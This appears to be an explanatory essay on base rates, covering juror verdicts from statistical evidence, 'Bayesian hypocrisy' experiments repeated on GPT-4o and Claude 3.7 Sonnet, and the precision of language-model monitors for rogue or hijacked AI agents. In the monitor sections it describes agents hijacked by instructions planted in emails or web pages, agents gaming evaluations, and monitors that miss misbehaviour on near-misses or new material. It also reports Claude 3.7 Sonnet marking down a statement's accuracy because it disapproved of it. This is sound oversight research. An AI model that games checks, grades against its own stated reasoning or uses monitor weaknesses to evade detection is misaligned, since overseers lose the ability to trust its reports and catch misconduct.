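In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells gave mock jurors a civil case, which Tripp (2010) describes in *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability*. A bus swerved and killed Mrs Prob's dog on a road that only two companies use, Blue Bus and Grey Bus. Mrs Prob is colour-blind, so she can't say which company's bus it was. Some jurors heard an official testify that Blue Bus owned 80% of the buses and accounted for 80% of the traffic on the road. Others heard that an attendant at a weigh station, ten minutes' drive away, had logged a blue bus ten minutes before the accident, and that his log entries were right 80% of the time.

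A civil jury should find a company liable if it is more likely than not to be responsible. Both groups of jurors gave similar probabilities that Blue Bus was responsible, well above 50%. But most of those who had heard the traffic figures did not find the company liable, while those who had heard about the log were far more willing to. This gap between probability and verdict is called the Wells effect.

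Wells's jurors included the base rate in their probabilities but then wouldn't act on it. If that was a mistake, it was different from the one made by people who answered 80% in the cab problem, who left the base rate out. The jurors hadn't discounted the traffic figures either, for instance by supposing that Grey Bus might have worse drivers, since that would have lowered their probabilities too.

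Wells proposed that evidence affects a verdict only if the verdict affects what the juror believes about the evidence. If a grey bus killed the dog, the attendant's entry was probably wrong, but the traffic figures would be true whichever bus did it, so a juror can accept them and still find for the company. Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999), in *Jurors' use of naked statistical evidence*, repeated Wells's study and tested this explanation against several others. By Tripp's account, their results contradicted it. The results also ruled out a preference for human witnesses, because jurors accepted a computer program's conclusion about the bus as readily as a person's. The best-supported explanation was that jurors hesitate when they can easily imagine the defendant being innocent, but direct measures of what jurors imagined accounted for only part of the effect.

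Sykes and Johnson (1999) instead tested whether surprise explains verdicts. They asked whether jurors find against the more likely company when they would be surprised to learn that the less likely one was responsible. Surprise helped to explain verdicts when a witness said he believed Blue Bus was responsible, but not when jurors had only the statistics. For her undergraduate thesis, Tripp ran her own experiment with 152 students, some of whom memorised a long colour sequence while they judged the case. She thought the results supported the idea that verdicts depend on slow, deliberate thinking, but called for further studies.

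### Should a verdict rest on statistics alone?

The jurors can reasonably argue that a verdict should depend on what happened in the particular case. Imagine 100 accidents on a road where Blue Bus runs 80% of the traffic and both companies drive equally well. A court that went by traffic share would find Blue Bus liable for all 100, including the 20 for which Grey Bus was responsible, and Grey Bus would never pay damages, however carelessly its drivers behaved.

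Now suppose the companies share the road equally and the court relies on the attendant's log. The log attributes 40 of Blue Bus's 50 accidents to Blue Bus, along with 10 of Grey Bus's 50. Each company pays for 50 accidents, 40 of which it caused. The court makes 20 mistakes in either system, but under the log they fall on both companies, and a company that drives more safely pays less. Someone who cares about these differences can consistently say "80% likely" and "not liable", unless the law defines liability by probability alone.

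The defence doesn't cover all the evidence, however. In another version of the case, which Tripp reproduces, an investigator compared the tyre tracks with every bus in the county. They matched eight of Blue Bus's ten buses and two of Grey Bus's ten. The prior odds are even and the tracks are four times as likely to come from a blue bus, so the probability is again 80%. Tyre tracks are evidence about this accident, since a different bus might well have left different ones. Tripp reports that jurors have still been less willing to find liability from the tracks than from the log. The ease of imagining innocence can explain that difference more readily than fairness to the company can, since it takes little effort to picture one of the two matching grey buses on the road.

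A grader could show the same gap. Suppose the log of an AI agent's run is incomplete, and the question is whether the agent deleted a user's files. In one prompt, agents of this kind delete files in 80% of such runs. In another, they delete files in 50% of such runs, and a monitor that is right 80% of the time has raised an alarm. The probability that the agent deleted the files is 80% in both cases. If a grader gave that probability both times but flagged only the run with the alarm, a test that recorded only probabilities would miss the gap.

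### Judging a person who uses a base rate

In *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others* (Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji, 2019), participants read that a man and a woman had each performed surgery, and that a "Person X" then said the man was more likely to be a doctor. In one sample of 199 people, 93% said the two were equally likely to be doctors. They rated Person X's statement for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence on scales from 1 to 7, and the median of their average ratings was 1.75. Many called the statement sexist. In another experiment, participants could share up to 30 cents with Person X. The median gift was 15 cents if Person X had said the man and woman were equally likely to be doctors, and nothing if Person X had said the man was more likely to be one.

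Other participants estimated probabilities themselves and came close to what Bayes' rule implied from their own figures. Cao and colleagues called it "Bayesian hypocrisy" when people use base rates about men and women and then criticise others for doing so.

Vitali and Banaji repeated these experiments with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and reanalysed the human data for comparison. Their main study had 840 sessions per model. Each session began with a man and a woman who worked for an airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. The model estimated how likely the man was to be the pilot, then revised its estimate after reading that either the man or the woman, depending on the session, had recently spoken to air traffic control. It also estimated what share of pilots and of flight attendants speak to air traffic control, either before or after the other questions. After some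 unrelated trivia, the model read about the two people who had performed surgery and rated Person X. The table gives medians, except for the share that agreed.

| | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the man is the pilot, before the evidence | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Chance that a man who spoke to air traffic control is the pilot | 93.5% | 99% | 100% |
| Chance that a woman who did so is the pilot | 77.5% | 95% | 95% |
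| Agreed that the man and woman who operated are equally likely to be doctors | 79% | 100% | 100% |
| Rating of Person X as fair, just and accurate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Rating of Person X as intelligent | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the lowest possible mark for fairness and justness in all 840 sessions, and for accuracy in 99.6% of them. In the money experiment, it always gave Person X nothing if Person X favoured the man, and 15 cents otherwise. GPT-4o gave about 15 cents in both cases, so its low ratings barely affected the amount.

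Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models reproduce human hypocrisy in a stronger form, but how much stronger depends on the comparison. When the surgery question came without the pilot problem before it, GPT-4o's median rating was 2.00 and the human median was 1.75, and a rank test found no reliable difference. People who had just worked through the pilot problem were much milder, with a median of 3.25, while the models' ratings hardly changed. Making the estimate themselves may have led people to see Person X's point, but the human figures come from different samples, so this is only suggestive.

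### What the models' own numbers imply

The charge of hypocrisy assumes that Person X reasoned correctly by the models' own standards. Vitali and Banaji's experiment with a doctor and a nurse lets us check this, because the models had to state what share of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. Claude 3.7 Sonnet put the share of nurses at exactly 0% in all 420 sessions, and GPT-4o did so in 99.3% of its 420. If no nurse performs surgery, a man or woman who does is certainly a doctor, whatever the prior. On those numbers, "equally likely" is the right answer and Person X is wrong, so the models are consistent in giving Person X a low mark for accuracy.

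The models' direct answers fit this. After reading that the man had operated, GPT-4o gave a median probability of 95% that he was the doctor, and it gave the same median for the woman. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's median was 100% for both. The models gave these answers in separate sessions from their ratings of Person X, but the zero difference between the man and the woman varied so little that the rating sessions would very probably have produced it too.

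The charge applies more to people. Only about 35% of them gave nurses a zero chance of performing surgery. Among the rest, the typical figures made surgery about 3.3 times as likely for a doctor as for a nurse. Suppose the man starts with a 70% chance of being the doctor and the woman with 30%. With that ratio, his chance rises to 89% if he operated, while hers rises to only 59% if she did. Someone with those beliefs agrees with Person X, even if they don't admit it.

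The zeros also make the doctor problem a poor test of base-rate use. With a zero estimate, the prior makes no difference, so a model that ignored how many doctors are men would still get the right posterior. Vitali and Banaji note that zero estimates push the correct posterior to 100%, and treat this as a sign of rigid, rule-based thinking, but they don't apply the point to the ratings of Person X in their discussion. 0% is also closer to the truth than the human average of 16%, since nurses assist at operations but rarely perform them.

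The pilot problem seems to offer better evidence of inconsistency. There too the models nearly always answered that no flight attendants speak to air traffic control, which means the person must be the pilot, whether a man or a woman. But their median answers were four or five points lower for the woman than for the man. If those answers of zero are exact, this gap is an error in the estimates rather than a use of Bayes' rule that the models later condemned.

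A stated 0% may also be rounded. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's median estimate for the woman rose from 5% to 95%, which implies that the evidence was 361 times as likely for a pilot as for a flight attendant. If every pilot speaks to air traffic control, about 0.3% of flight attendants would have to do so, and 0.3% rounds to zero. If so, the model handled the pilot problem well. But if 0.3% of nurses also operate, and 21% of doctors do, as the model typically estimated, then its median prior of 67% gives 99.3% for the man and 97.2% for the woman. Person X would be right by about two percentage points, so the lowest possible mark for accuracy would be hard to defend.

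The two sets of answers are fully consistent only if the zero is exact for nurses and rounded for flight attendants. That is possible, and the equal medians in the doctor problem fit it, so the main study doesn't establish that the models contradicted themselves. Vitali and Banaji argue that their design addresses the suspicion that a model is merely reacting to a taboo, because the model gave both the estimate and the rating in the same session. But the estimate was about pilots and the rating was about doctors, and a person can reasonably think the evidence settles one case and not quite the other.

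### Accuracy and fairness

Someone can think Person X is right and still call the statement unfair without contradiction. The European Union bars insurers from charging men and women different premiums, though the groups differ in risk. A person can accept the risk figures and still support the rule, because it limits how insurers may use them. Two of the four ratings, fairness and justness, concern limits of this kind, so a low mark there isn't a reasoning error. An error would have to appear in the mark for accuracy, or perhaps intelligence.

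The main study can't separate these well because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings were almost all 1. The experiments with other occupations are more informative. In those experiments, a man and a woman had both carved up a pig, put out a fire or poured concrete, and Person X said the man was more likely to be a butcher, firefighter or construction worker. These activities are much weaker evidence of someone's occupation than performing surgery is. Plenty of people who aren't butchers cut up pigs, for example, so the base rate should matter. If 2% of the men and 0.5% of the women in some group are butchers, and a butcher is 20 times as likely as anyone else to have carved up a pig, then a man who has done so has a 29% chance of being a butcher, and a woman who has done so has a 9% chance.

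Claude 3.7 Sonnet nevertheless answered "equally likely" about the butcher in all 210 sessions and gave Person X a median rating of 1. GPT-4o answered the same way in 96% of sessions, with a median rating of 3. Nobody asked the models for likelihoods here, so we can't check their ratings against their own estimates. But the two people would be equally likely only under an implausible assumption, such as that only butchers ever carve up pigs.

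The firefighter case shows a contradiction more directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed in 61% of sessions that the man was more likely to be a firefighter, then rated Person X, who had said the same. Its average rating across all sessions was 2.39. Even if every session that disagreed with Person X gave the minimum of 1, the sessions that agreed averaged at most about 3.3, below the neutral 4. The same calculation gives at most 2.4 for fairness and justness. For accuracy and intelligence it gives at most 4.1, so at best the model gave roughly neutral marks on those qualities to a statement it had just endorsed.

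The gap between the two kinds of rating was larger for GPT-4o. In the construction worker case, it agreed with Person X in 44% of sessions, and its ratings averaged 4.2 for accuracy and intelligence but 3.0 for fairness and justness. Someone who thought the statement defensible but unfair would respond similarly.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore seems to have let disapproval of a statement about men and women lower the marks it gave for accuracy, which is a narrower charge than hypocrisy about Bayes' rule. This is a concern for developers when a rubric grades correctness and the answer relies on a difference between social groups. For example, a doctor's note that a patient's sex makes one diagnosis more likely could lose marks for accuracy when it should gain them.

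The experiments can't show whether graders mark down statistical reasoning in general, because every scenario compared a man with a woman. Matched scenarios about objects would help, such as one where Person X says a smoking laptop is more likely to have a faulty battery if it comes from a batch with many recalls. If a grader accepts this reasoning about laptops but rejects it about people, the cause is a social norm rather than a misunderstanding of base rates.

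The number of sessions also overstates how much evidence there is. The 840 sessions per model repeated eight versions of the prompts, so they measure how consistently a model answers a few questions and provide little evidence of how it would answer others. In the experiments on the other occupations, both models' ratings shifted when the prompt mentioned the woman before the man, but the order made no reliable difference to people's ratings. Both models have also long been superseded. Vitali and Banaji correctly predicted that Claude would be the harsher judge because Anthropic trains it on an explicit set of values, but the two models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show that this was the reason.

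### Sample size in graded reports

Graders also have to decide whether a text treats its statistics with enough caution. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) provides some evidence from California, where the Racial Justice Act of 2020 lets defendants challenge convictions and sentences with statistics on racial disparities. Komarla's platform, Redo.io, holds 95,000 prison records. Ordinary code compares how often two ethnic groups received a given sentence, and GPT-5-mini writes a report on the results for lawyers.

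Komarla had 30 of these reports scored from 0 to 1 on several dimensions by people with at least advanced undergraduate training in statistics and by GPT-5-mini itself. Both had the rubric and the raw results. The model scored each report 15 times on each dimension. Where the rubric scored a dimension separately for different statistical methods, the table gives the range.

| Dimension | GPT-5-mini as grader | People |
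|---|---|---|
| Attributes disparities to the system, not to a group's behaviour | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Explains p-values | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Explains confidence intervals | 0.76–0.79 | 0.80 |
| States the limits of the data | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Reconciles the statistical methods | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Puts sample size in context | 0.49–0.50 | 0.59–0.61 |

Sample size was the weakest dimension for both. The reports often gave the number of people in each group but didn't explain what a small number meant for the result. In one comparison of Black and White prisoners, the odds ratio for drug crimes was 0.48, which suggests Black prisoners had about half the odds of the outcome. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.09 to 2.38, so the data were also compatible with Black prisoners having more than twice the odds. A lawyer who reads only the odds ratio could badly misjudge the case.

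GPT-5-mini's writing had this weakness, but the same model detected it as a grader and gave lower marks than people did. This is mildly encouraging, since a model might be expected to overlook its own habits when grading its own work. But the rubric explicitly included sample size, and a grader told only to assess quality might not check it. Similar average marks also don't show that the model and the people marked down the same reports.

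Nor does a stricter mark have to be a better one. Komarla's rubric says that a well-balanced analysis generally needs at least a 60–40 split between the two groups, which is a poor guide to reliability. The uncertainty in an odds ratio depends on the number of people in each of the four cells of the table, here $A$ and $B$ for one group (with and without the outcome) and $C$ and $D$ for the other. The standard error of its logarithm is approximately

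$$\sqrt{\frac1A+\frac1B+\frac1C+\frac1D}.$$

Suppose that 6 of 12 people in one group received a harsh sentence and 2 of 8 in the other. The groups split the sample exactly 60–40 and the odds ratio is 3, but the 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 21. If the numbers are instead 450 of 900 and 25 of 100, the split is 90–10 and the odds ratio is still 3, with an interval from 1.9 to 4.8. The second comparison is less balanced but much more informative. A grader that followed the rubric exactly could mark down a report for using it.

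The score for reconciling methods involves base rates more directly. In both examples, the risk of a harsh sentence is 50% in one group and 25% in the other, so the relative risk is 2 while the odds ratio is 3. If the risks were 2% and 1%, the relative risk would still be 2, but the odds ratio would fall to 2.02. A report that presents an odds ratio of 3 as "three times as likely" exaggerates the disparity by an amount that depends on how common the outcome is. GPT-5-mini's marks on this dimension varied the most between repeated gradings of the same report, with an average standard deviation of 0.11.

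Komarla's study compares the grader with people on reports whose faults nobody had identified in advance. To test whether a grader penalises unsupported statistical claims, a researcher would need to introduce them deliberately. The researcher could take a sound report and remove the warning about a small sample, describe an interval that includes 1 as clear proof of a disparity, or present the odds ratio as a relative risk. Each change should lower the score, but changing only the wording, or making the report sound more confident where the data justify it, should not affect it.

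## What a flag means when the behaviour is rare

Even a grader that reasons well about statistics can mislead people who forget how rare the behaviour is. Developers often validate a grader on a test set where about half the cases are bad, then run it on traffic where one in fifty or one in a thousand is bad. If they trust its flags equally on both, they, not the grader, are neglecting the base rate. Axelsson described this problem in 2000 for software that detects computer intrusions, and several evaluations from 2026 measure it for language models.

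### Precision as a function of the base rate

Write $s$ for a grader's sensitivity, $f$ for its false positive rate and $\pi$ for the base rate. Bayes' rule then gives the precision:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}.$$

In odds form, this becomes

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{s}{f}.$$

The first factor depends only on the population and the second only on the grader. At any given base rate, the ratio $s/f$ therefore determines the precision. In the earlier example of 1,000 transcripts, this ratio was 18, which gave a precision of 95% on a balanced set and 27% at a base rate of 2%.

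For at least half of the flags to be right, the ratio of sensitivity to false positive rate, $s/f$, must be at least $(1-\pi)/\pi$, where $\pi$ is the base rate. That is 11.5 at a base rate of 8%, 49 at 2% and 999 at 0.1%. At a base rate of 2%, even a grader that catches every bad case needs a false positive rate of about 2% or less. Halving the false positive rate doubles the ratio, while raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% multiplies it by only 1.11.

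The odds form also converts precision measured on one mix of cases into precision on another. A precision of 90% on a balanced set means odds of 9 to 1, so a flag multiplies the prior odds by 9. At a base rate of 2%, the prior odds are 1 to 49, so the odds after a flag are 9 to 49, which is a precision of about 16%.

*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for catching AI agents that go rogue, does this calculation for two monitors. A language-model judge caught 95.4% of the rogue cases and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others, while a pattern-matching monitor caught 86% and wrongly flagged 78%. At a base rate of 8.1%, the judge's precision is about 60% and the pattern matcher's is 8.9%, so a flag from the pattern matcher barely raises the probability that a case is rogue. The 8.1% is the share of rogue cases in the benchmark's own test set, though *StepShield* presents it as realistic. At a base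 rate of 2%, the judge's precision would be 26%.

Guarantees about false alarms are easy to misread for the same reason. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines false alarm risk as the probability that a monitor raises an alarm at some point in an output, given that the output is safe. Capping this risk at 5% limits the false positive rate, not the share of alarms that are false. If 2% of outputs are unsafe, the monitor could flag 49 of the 980 safe outputs in every 1,000. Even if it also caught all 20 unsafe ones, 71% of its alarms would be false.

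Longer runs give a monitor more chances to raise a false flag. A monitor that checks 20 steps separately and wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps will flag at least one step in about 18% of harmless runs, if its errors at different steps are independent. If the base rate is a share of runs, the false positive rate in the formula has to be the share of harmless runs that get flagged.

### Evaluations with and without a base rate

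*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can predict misconduct by an AI agent. It pairs ethical and unethical sequences of actions for the same task, such as running PhD admissions, and cuts off each unethical sequence before its first openly unethical step. The model must predict from the steps it is given whether the sequence will end in misconduct.

Half of the sequences are unethical, so the researchers recalculated precision for a base rate of 8%, roughly the share of users' queries that were malicious in earlier studies of real chatbot use. They acknowledge in a footnote that malicious queries from users are not the same as misconduct by models, and say they use the figure only as the closest proxy.

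In this study, a monitor counts as informative if it misses at most 25% of the unethical sequences and has a precision of at least 70%. None of the seven models in the main comparison met both thresholds overall. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 100% but missed 31% of the unethical sequences. Gemma3-27B missed only 14%, but about two thirds of its flags would be false. GPT-5.4 met both thresholds on academic tasks alone, where it missed 22%.

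The overall result barely depends on the doubtful 8% base rate. A model's miss rate doesn't change with the base rate, and Gemma3-27B is the only one of the seven models that misses few enough cases. By the odds formula, its precision would reach 70% only if more than about 27% of sequences were unethical. Precision is more sensitive to the base rate. The non-reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B has a precision of 89% at a base rate of 8%, but would have 66% at 2%.

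F1 scores from a balanced test set can also favour the wrong model. In the benchmark's main results, Gemma3-27B had a higher F1 score than GPT-5.4, 0.839 against 0.815. Because the set was balanced, Gemma3-27B's false alarms lowered its precision, and therefore its F1, only slightly. Where misconduct is rare, GPT-5.4's flags would be far more reliable than Gemma3-27B's.

Fabricated citations are a more practical case, because conferences already screen for them. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) asked language models whether bibliography entries were genuine. On the main test set, where just over half the entries were fabricated or altered, about 71% of GPT-5.1's flags were right. If only 2% of entries were fabricated or altered, its precision would be 4.0%, so 24 of every 25 flagged entries would be genuine. The table compares GPT-5.1 with three other models and with a simple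 check of whether an entry's DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication, leads anywhere.

| | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Ratio | Precision at 50% | Precision at 2% | Precision at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.476 | 0.050 | 9.5 | 90% | 16.3% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.906 | 0.154 | 5.9 | 85% | 10.7% | 2.9% |
| DOI check | 0.218 | 0.043 | 5.1 | 84% | 9.4% | 2.5% |
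| GPT-5.1 | 0.837 | 0.411 | 2.0 | 67% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.911 | 0.702 | 1.3 | 56% | 2.6% | 0.6% |

Precision depends on sensitivity as well as the false positive rate. The DOI check has the lowest false positive rate but only the third-best precision, because it catches so few fabrications.

Kim and colleagues say that published findings only loosely support the 2% base rate. The company GPTZero found fabricated citations in 53 (1.1%) of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. The share of individual citations that are fabricated must be much lower, since a paper cites dozens of works. If every paper had 50 references and each affected paper had two fabricated ones, the base rate would be about 0.04%, and only about one in 240 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags would be right. Submissions may contain more fabrications than accepted papers, but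 a 2% base rate still seems to favour the verifiers.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has 1,505 examples of misbehaviour, including insecure code, giving in to a user's wrong suggestion and gaming an evaluation. Each is paired with a benign answer to the same request. The paper reports miss rates and false alarm rates for 22 models, but not precision. These rates suit a balanced set because neither depends on the mix of good and bad cases. To work out how likely a flagged answer is to be misbehaviour, readers have to supply a base rate themselves.

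When asked for a plain yes or no, Gemini-2.5-Flash, for example, missed 15% of the misbehaviour and wrongly flagged 36% of the benign answers. On the balanced set, 70% of its flags were correct. At a base rate of 2%, only 4.6% would be correct, or about 21 false alarms for each true one.

A base rate also helps developers choose between prompts. Asking Gemini-2.5-Flash to quote evidence lowered its miss rate to 7% but raised its false alarm rate to 58%. In 1,000 cases with 20 bad ones, the plain prompt would produce about 370 flags and catch 17 of the 20. The evidence prompt would produce about 587 flags and catch 18 or 19. A developer might accept over 200 extra flags for one or two more catches, but that tradeoff isn't obvious from the two error rates alone.

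Training a model for the task can greatly improve the ratio of true to false flags, but not for every kind of misbehaviour. After Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B on insecure code, its miss rate on that kind of misbehaviour was 0.00 and its false alarm rate was 0.03. At a base rate of 2%, about 40% of its flags would be correct. The same model missed 86% of the coding cases that involved gaming an evaluation.

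### What AUROC leaves out

Many detectors score each case and flag those above a threshold the developer picks. Plotting sensitivity against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, the AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. Laubrock applied this measure to models' confidence ratings.

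AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing results from different test sets. But it gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, and most of that range is useless when bad cases are rare. At a base rate of 2%, half the flags can be correct only if the false positive rate is about 2% or less, and that part of the curve contributes at most about 0.02 to the AUROC.

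Two detectors with the same AUROC can therefore have very different precision when the behaviour is rare. Suppose both have an AUROC of 0.9. One scores 80% of the bad cases above every good case and scatters the other 20% randomly among the good ones, so it can catch 80% of the bad cases with no false alarms. The other scatters all the bad cases randomly among the highest-scoring fifth of the good cases. Its true positive rate is never more than five times its false positive rate, so its precision at a base rate of 2% is at most about 9%.

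*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) measured the problem on real detectors. An agent is hijacked when instructions planted in something it reads, such as an email or a web page, redirect it to an attacker's goal. The detectors examine records of finished sessions and send suspicious ones to an analyst.

One of these detectors is a logistic regression that uses the tools the agent called and features such as session length. Its AUROC was 0.879 on AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic sessions. The researchers set its threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. On the test data, it caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of the other sessions. If 2% of sessions were attacks, an analyst would receive 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, and about 15 would be real attacks, a precision of 0.076. Another detector had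 a slightly higher AUROC, 0.936, but its precision was three times as high, at 0.238.

The researchers also tested a language-model monitor, Meta's AlignmentCheck. At each step of a session, it gives a model the original request and the actions so far, and asks whether the newest action serves some purpose other than the user's. A single yes flags the session. On recorded sessions from another benchmark, AgentDojo, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.930 when it ran on Llama 3.3 70B. But the single-yes rule flagged 90% of the hijacked sessions and 17% of the benign ones. At a base rate of 2%, that gives a precision of 0.096.

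Abbasi and colleagues found eleven published evaluations of similar detectors, though not by a systematic search. In the test sets that included both normal and abnormal cases, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. They recommend reporting precision at a fixed threshold for stated base rates, such as 1% to 10%, alongside AUROC. Sensitivity at a fixed low false positive rate, such as 1% or 0.1%, is also useful because it describes the part of the ROC curve that matters when the behaviour is rare.

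Measuring such low false positive rates takes many negatives. One text-based detector in the study flagged none of 825 negatives, but the 95% interval for its false positive rate still extends to about 0.4%. At that upper limit, its precision might be as low as 77% at a base rate of 2%, and about 15% at a base rate of 0.1%. Similarly, GPT-5.4's perfect precision on *PreAct-Bench* does not establish that its false positive rate is zero, because the test was finite.

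Very low false positive rates are possible on some tasks. *HIDBench* (2026) tests whether language models can spot intrusions in records of computer activity. On one dataset, where attacks were easy to distinguish from normal activity, models averaged a false positive rate of 0.008% and a precision of 0.893. On more complex datasets, where attacks were mixed with normal behaviour, the models were less able to combine high precision with few false alarms.

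### Near-misses

A false positive rate is an average over different kinds of good case. Some are plainly harmless, and others resemble the bad behaviour without being it, such as an agent that emails a confidential file because its user asked it to. Machine-learning researchers call these near-misses hard negatives. If a share $h$ of the good cases are hard negatives, then

$$f=h\,f_{\text{hard}}+(1-h)\,f_{\text{plain}},$$

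and the overall rate can change a great deal while the grader and the base rate stay the same.

The logistic regression in Abbasi and colleagues' study flagged 11.8% of the plainly benign sessions and 38.7% of the hard negatives. In the benchmark's test set, 27% of the negatives are hard, so precision is 0.076 at a base rate of 2%. It would be 0.117 with only plain negatives and 0.039 with only hard ones. Going from all plain to all hard lowers precision as much as cutting the base rate from 2% to about 0.6% would. A precision figure is therefore incomplete without a description of the negatives as well as the base rate.

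Language models also react to surface features that some harmless cases share with bad ones. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found that models flagged many benign events in system records as possible attacks. Judging from the models' explanations, unusual object names and high volumes of activity triggered many of these false alarms. Both can occur on a busy computer that is not under attack.

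A model that checks citations can mistake a genuine paper for a fabrication simply because the paper is new. When Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on papers from after its training data ended, its false positive rate rose from 41% to 76%. Even if it had caught every fabrication, its precision at a base rate of 2% would have been 2.6%, barely better than picking entries at random. New papers tend to cite other new papers, so a conference checking its submissions would probably encounter many such citations.

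The mix of benign cases can also make a benchmark overstate the false-alarm rate. *AutoMonitor-Bench* pairs each benign answer with an example of misbehaviour in response to the same request, and some of those requests are harmful. Ordinary traffic contains far more requests for things like recipes and spreadsheet formulas, which should cause fewer false alarms. The 4.6% precision calculated for Gemini-2.5-Flash may therefore be an underestimate for a general chatbot, but about right for conversations that a filter has already marked as suspicious.

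A developer can better estimate a grader's false positive rate by running the grader on a random sample of the traffic it will monitor. If bad cases are rare, almost everything in the sample is good, so the share the grader flags will be close to its false positive rate on that traffic. Measuring sensitivity is harder because it requires finding enough real bad cases.

### When low precision is acceptable

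A balanced benchmark can still identify the grader with the most reliable flags, provided that it reports both sensitivity and the false positive rate. Kim and colleagues point out that the ranking of verifiers by precision is the same at any base rate. This follows from the odds formula, in which changing the base rate multiplies every grader's ratio of true to false flags by the same number.

This holds only if both rates stay the same on the new material. Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck on two language models and two benchmarks. At a base rate of 2% on AgentDojo, the version using Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a precision of 0.320, compared with 0.096 for the version using Llama. The 0.320 is uncertain, with an interval from 0.203 to 0.591, because the AgentDojo sample contained only 392 benign sessions. On AgentDrift, at the same base rate, the Llama version had the higher precision,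 at 0.073 compared with 0.054 for Claude. Detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance on AgentDojo. So a ranking that holds when attacks become more or less common can still change when the kind of attack or the surrounding activity changes.

A grader's false positive rate can vary with the prompt and over time. In Kim and colleagues' tests, rewording the prompt changed a model's false positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, though the ranking of models hardly changed. Claude Opus 4.7's false positive rate also rose from 7.2% in May to 15.4% in September, which they attribute to changes in the hosted service. If its sensitivity had stayed at 0.906, its precision at a base rate of 2% would have fallen from about 20% to 11%. Developers therefore can't assume that a single validation of a hosted grader will remain accurate.

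The most precise grader isn't always the most useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the best precision in the table but misses more than half of the fabrications. At a base rate of 2%, Claude Opus 4.7 would flag about 169 of 1,000 entries, including 18 of the 20 fabricated ones, for a precision of 10.7%. Checking 169 entries at random would find only three or four fabrications, so using the flags makes the search more than five times as efficient.

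A flag is worth checking when the precision exceeds $C/L$, where $C$ is the cost of a check that always shows whether the case is bad, and $L$ is the cost of missing a bad case. If a missed case costs 50 times as much as a check, the threshold is 2%, and even GPT-5.1's flags are worth checking. Kim and colleagues recommend a verifier with high sensitivity where a missed fabrication is very harmful or a later human review removes the false alarms. Where reviewers' time is the main limit, they recommend one with a low false positive rate.

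The check has to happen before anyone acts on the flag. Kim and colleagues stress that flagging a citation amounts to accusing a named author, and they advise treating a flag as a reason for human review rather than as a finding. They report that ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, ran an automated reference checker and rejected papers with confirmed fabrications, but also reported a significant false positive rate.

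A second automated check can help too. If two graders make independent errors, their likelihood ratios multiply when both flag a case. Two verifiers with Claude Opus 4.7's ratio of 5.9 would have a joint ratio of about 35, which would raise precision at a base rate of 2% from 11% to 41%. Sensitivity would fall from 91% to 82%, because both have to flag the case. The gain would probably be smaller than this, since two language models are likely to misjudge some of the same near-misses.

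Kim and colleagues show how much the rule for combining checks matters. They searched for every entry in three bibliographic databases. Flagging any entry missing from at least one database caught 84% of the bad entries but also flagged 73% of the genuine ones, because no database is complete. Flagging only entries missing from all three reduced the false positive rate to 4.9% but caught 25% of the bad entries. If 2% of entries are bad, switching from the first rule to the second raises precision, the share of flagged entries that are bad, from 2.3% to 9.5%.

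Second checks protect decisions about individual cases, but they protect a published rate only if someone applies them to the flags used to calculate it. If 2% of citations were fabricated and someone reported the share that GPT-5.1 flagged, the reported rate would be 42%. Recovering the true rate requires a statistical correction for the grader's errors.

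## Estimating the true rate from an imperfect grader

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978 for surveys that use an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is. Applied to a grader, the correction uses the share of cases the grader flags and the grader's sensitivity and specificity. A developer usually has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of cases that both people and the grader have labelled. When the behaviour is rare, a small error in the estimated specificity can be larger than the rate the developer wants to measure.

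### The bias and its correction

As before, $\pi$ is the base rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false positive rate. The apparent rate $a$ and its bias are

$$a=\pi s+(1-\pi)f,\qquad a-\pi=(1-\pi)f-\pi(1-s).$$

The bias in the apparent rate is the false flags minus the misses, both as shares of all transcripts. In the example of 1,000 transcripts, with a base rate of 2%, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, false flags add 4.9 percentage points and misses remove 0.2, so the apparent rate is 6.7%. For the same grader, the two errors would cancel at a base rate of one third, and above that the apparent rate would be too low.

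Solving the first equation for $\pi$ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

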